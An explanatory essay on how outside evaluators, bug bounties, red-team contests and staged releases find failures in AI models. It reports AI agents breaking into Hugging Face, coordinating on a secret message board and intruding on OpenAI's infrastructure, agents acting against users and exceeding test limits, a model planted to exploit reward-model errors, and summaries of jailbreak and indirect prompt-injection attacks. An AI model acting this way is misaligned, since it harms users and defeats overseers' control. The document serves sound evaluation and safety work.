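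According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, who can examine checkpoints and training data. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and to check whether a model has tried to do so during internal use. That is roughly 500 investigator-days, with far more time per person than outside testers usually get before a release, but the six are a single team working through an agreed list of four claims.

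## Giving outside researchers access before release

Apollo's six people will work with training data and internal records that few outsiders have seen. Most outside testers of an unreleased model can only send it questions and read the answers. An investigator's access limits which hypotheses they can test, and often which ones they think of, so how much ten more outsiders add to a testing effort depends heavily on whether they can see the training data or only chat with the model.

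### From questions to internal records

With the most limited form of access, a tester can only send prompts, usually through an API (a connection for software), and study the answers. This is enough to find a failure that shows in the answers, such as the reversal curse, but rarely enough to explain it. For example, if a model falsely claims to have finished a task, the tester may be unable to tell whether it was deceptive or had lost track. Some evaluators can also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. This helps explain such failures unless the model leaves out its real reasons.

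Outside researchers need more than a chat window to test an AI agent. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up Codex, the OpenAI software in which the model works as a coding agent. Testers who have to build such software without help may mistake a bad setup for a weak model.

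With a version that has no safeguards, investigators can test what the model would do if its protections failed. When an ordinary version refuses a request, they can't see the answer it would otherwise have given. METR had both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, so it could compare the two.

Investigators who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity, retrain it and collect as many answers as their computers can produce. With the training data, they can look for the cause of a failure or notice something odd that suggests a new one. For example, if many of the training examples reward a confident tone, someone reading them may wonder whether the model hides its doubts, which could take much longer to guess from its answers alone. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and analyse their training data,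 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Outside researchers can learn what the company has already noticed by talking to its staff and reading its records, such as logs of internal use and unpublished test results. An engineer may remember strange behavior that they had no time to investigate. Employees "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Records can also show whether a failure stayed unknown because nobody thought of it or because someone who did was ignored.

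Developers do not always grant these forms of access in this order. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. According to The Decoder, the four companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR could publish a company's private information only with that company's approval.

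Evaluators had far less access in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, testers in the early work on GPT-4 and Claude lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation, and their confidentiality agreements gave them no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found.

### An experiment with four teams

The closest thing to an experiment on access is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their errors. The researchers first taught the model about a list of such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others on the list that it had not been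 trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

Four teams had the same limited time to investigate a model, without knowing its objective or how it was trained. Three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and provoking unusual behaviour. The team that failed had the least access, since it could only query the model.

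Access may have decided the outcome, but four teams are too few to show that it did. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The teams also differed in skill and methods. All three teams with more access succeeded, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

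We can learn even less from the game about the effect of adding teams or time. Any two of the four teams would have included a winner, but one team with good access would also have been enough in this game. No team had twice as long as the others, so nobody knows whether the losing team needed better access or another week.

The planted objective was also easier to find in one respect than many real failures, because its makers had put documents about it in the training data. With the reversal curse, the training data stated most facts in only one direction, so no document would have looked suspicious, and a reader would have had to notice that the reverse statements were missing. Access to training data helps most when the data contains something related to the failure that looks strange to the reader.

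### What small outside teams have found

A few experienced outsiders can find weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. If the investigators worked five days a week, the two exercises took about 15 and 30 investigator-days. These results fit Brady and colleagues' experience that a new tester often finds important bugs soon after taking over. However, we can't tell how much the second person at OpenAI added without exact counts of the vulnerabilities, and both exercises tested monitoring systems rather than models.

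The American and British government institutes have tested OpenAI's products for longer. OpenAI described some results in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems available to the agent during a session. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. CAISI had used early access to learn how the product worked, but did its red teaming on the released version.

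CAISI's team combined specialists in ordinary computer security with specialists in AI agents. The successful attack needed both kinds of knowledge, so a larger team with only one kind of specialist might have missed it. This illustrates how differences between investigators can matter more than their number, though OpenAI had no comparison team of similar size whose members all had the same training.

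UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Its testers had non-public information about the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They worked in rounds, so they could attack the safeguards again after OpenAI had changed them. A dozen teams with one day each could not have checked the repairs this way. But OpenAI did not publish the number of testers or the date of each discovery, so readers cannot tell from this case how quickly new discoveries became less frequent.

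Rival developers can also act as outside investigators. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

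These models were already public, so the exchange was not a test before release. It does show a way to bring in another set of hypotheses with little extra work, because each company already had the tests and the people who understood them. But the companies' ideas about what might go wrong may overlap considerably, since they hire from the same small field and both were looking mainly for known kinds of failure, such as flattery, fabrication and help with misuse.

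### Six days of investigation at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at the company's offices for six days, and described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days, starting on 29 July. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express, they could study the logs only in the offices and stayed until 10 each night. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, in mid-August.

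An investigation that ended after the first two days would therefore have missed something important, which makes this one of the clearest cases for giving investigators more time. But the later visits also brought new material. According to a passage quoted by a reader of the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, OpenAI invited the team back to review additional data and run additional experiments. The final discovery may have depended on the new material, on the extra working days or on the two weeks in which the investigators could think about what they had seen.

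More people would have helped with the reading. OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, which over six days is at least 55 a day for each of the three investigators. Thirty people would have had about six a day each. But they would all have needed to learn the agents' private vocabulary, in which words such as "ResetNexus" had special meanings, and Wijk said the team felt comfortable with it only by the end.

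The three investigators left most of the reading to AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, because reading everything themselves was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Wijk found the AI analysis "very credulous", and it was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. Three people who depend on the same assistant can all repeat its mistakes, so they don't provide three fully independent checks.

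The investigation still changed what the public knew about the attack. People had thought that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators put the number at about 700 and found that the wider group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had discovered part of this itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company first disclosed the agents' secret message board at a conference on 5 August, between the investigators' first and last visits.

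The terms also kept the investigators away from much of the incident, which lasted about two months. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while the version on Redwood's website gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told reporters that the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Another week with the same records would not have revealed much about that intrusion.

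Redactions mattered less, since Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI said that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

### The agreements of November 2026

*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like an employee's, with desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out narrower terms for the company's four assessors.

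| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run |
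| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR's agreement is best suited to finding overlooked failures, because it explicitly includes those that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR can choose what to search for and change its approach as it learns. The four claims on Apollo's list all concern one danger, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as models subverting "their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms". Apollo's four months at OpenAI are therefore likely to improve the evidence about that danger more than they widen the range of hypotheses.

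Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the tests themselves. If a whole category of behaviour is missing, a newcomer may notice sooner than the people who wrote the tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce expects access to a handful of models, raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce can ask for more, though OpenAI may refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

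OpenAI says the access should help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics think the terms make that less likely. Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work.

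Letting outside researchers hear from employees only through a formal procedure seriously restricts discovery. An employee with a vague suspicion may mention it to a colleague over lunch but is much less likely to raise it formally, and that suspicion might be the hypothesis the outside researchers lack.

OpenAI also approves Transluce's embedded staff. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which are reasonable grounds for rejecting someone. But if a developer uses this power to choose people it finds comfortable to work with, it may lose some of the variety that makes outsiders useful.

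The restrictions on publishing mainly affect what the public learns. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with power over the company can learn of a failure in an internal model even if it is never published. Other developers, though, would not know to look for the same failure.

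OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and describes Goodfire's role as close to contract work. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given Altman's public promise.

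OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company also says its procedures balance access with security and confidentiality. These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, particularly for a company whose systems attackers want to break into, but the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

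Anthropic chose a different kind of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, although Anthropic wrote that such money should come from pooled or government funds. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A firm with that much business at stake may hesitate to pursue a hypothesis that could embarrass Anthropic, however many people it sends. By contrast, Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only computing power, equipment and a place to work.

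### Giving many researchers limited access

Apollo's roughly 500 investigator-days would give 100 researchers five days each. In the earlier example, only one person in ten could ever find the failure, and those who could would find it at a rate of 0.1 a day. The six investigators would have at most a 47% chance of finding it, compared with 98% for the 100 researchers. Even if the researchers spent four of their five days getting started, their chance would be 62%, the figure in the earlier table for 100 people with one day each.

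The comparison assumes that five days of queries are enough to expose the failure. If the only sign of it is in the training data or the logs, the 100 researchers may find nothing, while the six have months to look. A developer could use both, with a large group suggesting hypotheses from limited access and a small group investigating the promising ones with everything the company has. The small group would also know which suggestions had already failed.

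A large group needs legal protection and a way to report what it finds. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that legally protect people who follow the rules. Without such protection, a researcher who breaks a developer's terms of use while testing a model in good faith could lose their account or be sued, so some people with good ideas will not try them.

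Longpre and colleagues also want a shared system that passes each report to every developer and other organisation it may concern. Different companies' models often have similar flaws, so after one person finds a flaw, many testers can check other models for it within days. This could speed up discovery without more investigators or testing time. Most of the proposals concern models that people can already use, but a developer could offer the same protection and report form to researchers it invites before release.

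European rules give outsiders a more formal role. The AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025, as Constantin notes. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers should also use qualified independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, they should give an adequate number of external evaluators free access for continued monitoring. "Adequate" doesn't specify a number, so a company could claim to comply whether it gave access to one capable team or 50.

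### Leaks, accidents and goodwill

Giving more organisations access raises the chance that at least one finds a failure, but also the chance that at least one has a leak. If each has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten organisations and 63% with 100. A leak does more damage if the organisation holds the model's weights, because a thief can keep the model. With only an evaluator's login, a thief may be able to query the unreleased model until the company notices.

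Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting outsiders run experiments there. Having them work on site adds protection, but it requires desks and supervision and excludes anyone who cannot travel.

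Outside tests can go wrong in the same ways as internal ones. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some of these evaluations deliberately use weakened safeguards, so a containment mistake by a tester can be as dangerous as one by the developer. Each additional organisation that builds its own test environment needs the skill to contain the model, which a small group of academics may lack even if its ideas are excellent.

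Access takes staff time too. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalls how difficult it was to keep a model running for METR, with the right access controls, while Anthropic's engineers were rebuilding the systems around it. Both organisations were growing quickly and kept changing their points of contact. A company working with a hundred groups would need common tools and a permanent support team, or its engineers would spend the testing period answering emails.

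The same commenter proposes a rule that once at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR must have access too. Outside testing would then start much earlier than it would if access began a fixed number of days before release. The rule would also remove the need to negotiate access each time, which would reduce the dependence on goodwill that Lawrence Chan described. In a footnote to their report on Hugging Face, the three investigators wrote that their work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". An evaluator who expects to need permission again soon has a reason to be careful about which questions to ask.

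## Bug bounties and public testing contests

Outside evaluators usually have to negotiate with a developer over what they may see and publish. A bug bounty avoids most of this negotiation because the company announces what it will pay for and lets anyone who meets the entry rules try. AI developers borrowed the idea from software companies.

### How a bounty on an AI model works

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered money for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on every question asked. The prompt had to get answers to five set questions about biological dangers, starting from an empty conversation and without triggering the company's moderation.

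OpenAI opened applications on 23 April 2026. It invited testers from a vetted list and considered new applicants as they came in. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything participants wrote, received or found. The first person to get all five answers would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success. An employee could easily check a claim by running the prompt and counting the answers.

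Flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. A developer can retrain the model or update its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model writes. Either change may stop the reported attack but miss a variation on it, so keeping the bounty open also tests the fix.

The five questions reflect OpenAI's guess that somebody might seek help with biological weapons and that one prompt might defeat all the safeguards. Participants only had to find such a prompt. If one of them had noticed that GPT-5.5 gave worse medical advice late in a long conversation, the rules offered no reward for reporting it. A bounty like this draws many attempts to cause one named failure and few guesses about other failures.

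### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests that used similar amounts of labour over very different periods. In both, participants tried to get past classifiers meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving dangerous scientific help.

| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | One week in February 2025 |
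| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| System | Prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Apparently an improved version that refused far fewer |
| Task | Ten questions | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Highest reward | Up to $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The figure of 339 may be too low. In a chart of the results, it is the number of people who passed the first question, so others may have tried and failed.

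Comparing the two tests can't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more time. The larger group found one universal jailbreak in much less time than the invited group, which found none. The larger group put in roughly 530 hours a day, compared with about 50 in the invited bounty, although each person worked for fewer hours on average (11 instead of 16). But a difference of one jailbreak could be chance. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average in both tests, a group working for 3,000 hours would still have a 44% chance of finding none. The prototype was probably also harder to beat, because a system that refuses many harmless requests tends to block more attacks as well. The tests also had different questions, rewards and entry rules.

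In the public demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions during the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. If each success had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling on the last two would be under 1%. Participants seem to have needed several days to learn how the system behaved and work through the questions. If so, seven times as many people testing for a single day might have achieved less.

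The late successes have other possible explanations. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in stronger competitors, and the sixth and seventh days were a weekend, when people with jobs have more time. Whatever the reason, a demonstration that ended on Friday would have had the same result as the invited bounty.

Anthropic paid the four winning entrants $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of work across all participants. That is cheap for specialised work, which helps explain why companies like bounties. Most participants earned nothing, so the low price depends on people who enjoy the challenge or want the recognition.

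The definition of success also limited what the tests could reveal. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the invited bounty aimed only at a universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Reporting only that no universal jailbreak was found could lead readers to think that nobody got any forbidden answers.

Anthropic has since combined a paid crowd with expert teams. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit HackerOne with helping to run the human testing of the next generation of classifiers, and thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions.

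### Experts and the crowd in Gray Swan's contests

Unlike a standing bounty, a contest has an end date and a shared prize pool. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large contest with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The contest covered 22 models, including several that were not yet public, and 44 forbidden behaviours in simulated settings, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants got every model to misbehave in all the ways they were asked to try.

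In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers chose the 44 behaviours, so participants again tested other people's hypotheses. Each participant could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour. Participants could not use automated tools, and they could not share successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. The limit on sharing kept their ideas more independent but stopped them from building on each other's discoveries.

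With 22 models and 44 behaviours, there were 968 combinations to find. The 62,000 successes average about 64 per combination, so nearly all of them repeated a failure that someone else had already demonstrated. Repeats are useful to a developer that wants varied examples for training its defences, but far fewer people would have been enough to find out which models could be made to produce which behaviours.

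One very good participant might have been almost enough. On Gray Swan's (2025) leaderboard, five people tied for first place with 924 successes each. Since 924 is 21 times 44, each of them seems to have beaten 21 of the models on all 44 behaviours. The top ten, about 0.5% of the participants, had 8,955 successes in total, which is about 14% of the overall total if that total counts successes in the same way. The other participants produced most of the successes, but each of the leaders came close to covering the full list of models and behaviours within a month.

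A follow-up contest has better data on how the work was divided. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 464 participants' attempts to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails or web pages. The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. If the same 50 people led both counts, they averaged about 4,800 attempts each, against about 80 for everyone else, and succeeded at roughly the same rate per attempt. They had more successes because they tried far more often, although they may also have chosen harder targets.

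The most widely useful ideas came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues grouped nearly identical successful attacks and found five groups that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups each came from a single participant. Successes against two of the models rose sharply around the time attacks of this kind appeared.

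This is some of the best evidence from AI testing that the number of investigators matters. If the organisers had admitted a random half of the participants, they would have had about a 6% chance of including all four of those people. Someone else might have thought of the same attacks later, though, and choosing half the participants by past results might have kept all four if they already had strong records.

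Over the whole contest, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of the slowdown that the 1/t law predicts. But participants could score again by reusing a successful method on another model or scenario, so total successes can keep rising long after new methods have become rare. The contest also can't show how a larger crowd would have fared against a given model, because most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

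Gray Swan now repeats the contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August, and a three-week public bounty on agents as customers use them. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced a challenge with a $300,000 prize pool, its largest so far. Regular rounds let experienced participants apply what they know to each new model, and newcomers can still join.

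### Which bounties accept alignment failures

Most of this money goes towards finding misuse, in which a person deliberately gets a model to do something harmful. In an alignment failure, by contrast, the model acts against its developer's or user's wishes without anybody attacking it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Anthropic's bug bounty focuses on misuse. On 22 May 2025, the company moved existing participants to an invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current version, which pays for universal jailbreaks that get past the classifiers on released models. Anthropic sometimes adds a targeted programme for classifiers it has not yet launched, so that participants can find weaknesses before customers depend on those classifiers.

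OpenAI has turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July 2026, and the programme continued with GPT-5.6. OpenAI also doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Google DeepMind has helped pay for Gray Swan's contests. In these contests, agents take unauthorised actions only because a participant has attacked them.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, which is the closest thing to a bounty for alignment failures. It covers attacks that hijack an agent, leaks of the company's confidential information and ways around account restrictions, but not ordinary jailbreaks. It also accepts reports of an OpenAI agent taking other potentially harmful actions, if the harm is plausible and material. A customer whose agent deleted important files to finish a task might qualify, even though nobody had attacked the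 agent.

The terms of OpenAI's bug bounty for abuse and safety risks still favour failures that are easy to reproduce and repair. A report of a hijacked agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that testers can reproduce consistently. A fault that appears in one task in a thousand is unlikely to earn that much, but an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would show it about a thousand times each day. The top reward is less than a sixth of what OpenAI offers for the biology jailbreak it has already anticipated.

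OpenAI may pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model that overstates its own success can harm users, but fixing it may take months of changes to its training rather than a discrete step. These conditions make sense for a team that has to act on reports, but they discourage people from reporting the kinds of failure that developers understand least.

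### The work of checking reports

When organizers define the failure in advance, software can do most of the checking. In the first Gray Swan contest, a program tested whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, or three language models voted on whether the attempt had succeeded. Participants could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and then ask UK AISI's staff for a decision. In the follow-up contest, participants submitted 67,634 attempts for judging. Judging them by hand at five minutes each would have taken one person about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

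Automated judges make mistakes, especially when people have a financial reason to satisfy the wording of a rule. Zou and colleagues describe an entry that passed as forbidden French because the agent had repeated the word "week-end" 100 times. Automated judges can also refuse to give a score, as Anthropic's did for about 1% of submissions in the public demonstration. They depend, too, on somebody knowing the answer beforehand. The grading instructions in Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tell the judge to compare each response with a list of expected topics.

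A valid report can fail a check because a model may not respond the same way twice. If an attack works half the time, an employee who tries it once will wrongly reject the report in half of cases. Four tries reduce that risk to about 6% but take four times as long. Checking a report of an unfamiliar failure takes even longer, because staff must also decide whether it is a failure and whether it duplicates an earlier report.

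Language models have made reports much easier to write but no easier to check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty at the end of January 2026 because invalid reports had overwhelmed them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had first tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Those he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. From February, curl accepted reports through GitHub without paying for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

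A complete ban on AI would also have made curl miss real bugs. According to a news report excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. But his small team had to find them among the rest.

More reporters can slow discovery down when a team can't check every report. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week and receives 20, of which five are real. New reporters then send another 80 a week, with two more real faults among them. If the team can't tell in advance which reports are real, it will confirm an average of 1.4 faults a week instead of five, even though the reporters have found seven.

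AI developers can reduce the number of reports their staff must check by vetting entrants or requiring a reliable demonstration of each failure. But vetting may exclude somebody with an unusual idea, and requiring a reliable demonstration excludes rare failures. Developers could also set aside some prizes for failures outside any published list, have people judge them, and limit each participant to two entries. Entrants would then have a reason to submit their most surprising discoveries instead of every variation. With 500 participants and half an hour per report, checking would take at most 500 hours, less than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to judge Gray Swan's follow-up contest.

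## Staged release and discovery by users

Most ordinary users aren't trying to make a model fail, unlike people who enter a bounty or contest, but they have far more conversations with it than any group of testers could. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to successively larger groups of users and can stop between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as meant for work that reduces risk, such as watching for malicious use or studying possible harms.

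Users can come across failures too rare for testers to have seen, and they can try things that nobody at the company had thought of. Amodei recalled in February 2023 that, when he worked at OpenAI, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could write JavaScript for websites. He said some abilities emerge only after a developer has released a model to a million people, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Users could discover an unexpected failure in the same way. If only one person in a thousand would think of the right question, a million users almost certainly include some who would.

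### How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

If a failure appears independently in a share p of conversations, the chance that n conversations show at least one case is about

1 − e^(−pn).

If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, 100,000 test conversations have a 9.5% chance of showing it. After release, 100 million conversations a day produce about 100 cases. The testers may have done nothing wrong, since they would have missed the failure about nine times out of ten.

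If n trials show no case of a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so e^(−pn) = 0.05 and pn is almost exactly 3. A developer with 100,000 clean conversations can therefore claim that the failure affects at most three conversations in 100,000. With 100 million conversations a day, that limit still allows 3,000 cases a day. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million clean conversations.

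Only the total number of conversations matters here, not how the testers divide them. But the test conversations must resemble the ones users will have. If a failure appears only after 15 questions and every tester stops after five, even three million conversations without a failure put no upper limit on how often users will encounter it.

### What a smaller first stage saves

One odd answer rarely convinces a developer that something is wrong. Suppose staff recognise the one-in-a-million failure after ten cases and need two more days to fix or withdraw the model. After a full release, ten cases occur in about two and a half hours, and another 200 occur during the next two days. If the model handles 1% of the conversations, ten cases take ten days to occur, but only two more follow before the model is fixed or withdrawn.

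| Share of use in the first stage | Days until recognition | Total cases before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 210 |
| 10% | 1 | 30 |
| 1% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 10 |

A smaller stage prevents cases only during the response time, because ten people have to encounter the failure before it is recognized, whatever the stage's size. Starting with 10% of use instead of all of it prevents 180 cases and delays recognition by less than a day. Going from 10% to 1% prevents only 18 more cases and delays recognition by nine more days, and going down to 0.1% prevents fewer than two more and adds another 90 days. If the developer could withdraw the model in half a day, a full release would cause 60 cases instead of 210.

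If a stage ends too early, the failure can reach all users. A developer that always ends the 1% stage after a week will see seven cases on average and has only a 17% chance of seeing at least ten. Even ten cases may be too many if each does serious damage, so a developer cannot rely on users to discover the most dangerous failures.

Users also have to notice a failure and report it. If only one affected user in 100 does so, ten reports require 1,000 cases. A full release then takes ten days to produce ten reports and causes 1,200 cases in total. The 1% stage would take 1,000 days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then. Raising the reporting rate to one in ten would speed up the reports as much as giving the model to ten times as many people, without exposing anyone else.

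Once someone suspects a failure, staff can search any old conversations the company has kept instead of waiting for reports. For its Mythos models, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If it deletes the data after that, staff who first suspect a failure two months into a stage can't search conversations from the first month.

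### Bing Chat and the complaints of November 2022

In February 2023, Microsoft gave selected people in over 169 countries a preview of the Bing search engine's new chatbot, which was built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first seven days, reports that 71% of users gave the chatbot's answers a "thumbs up", but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into a tone its designers had not intended. That description was mild, given that the chatbot had told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

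Microsoft thought that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it. It soon limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. It said that the vast majority found their answers within five questions and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft could impose this limit quickly because it did not need to repair the model first, but the limit also cut off harmless long conversations.

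Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft's own findings make that hard to accept. Any employee could have asked the chatbot 15 questions in an afternoon, and a tester who suspected long conversations were a problem would have needed only a few attempts to confirm it.

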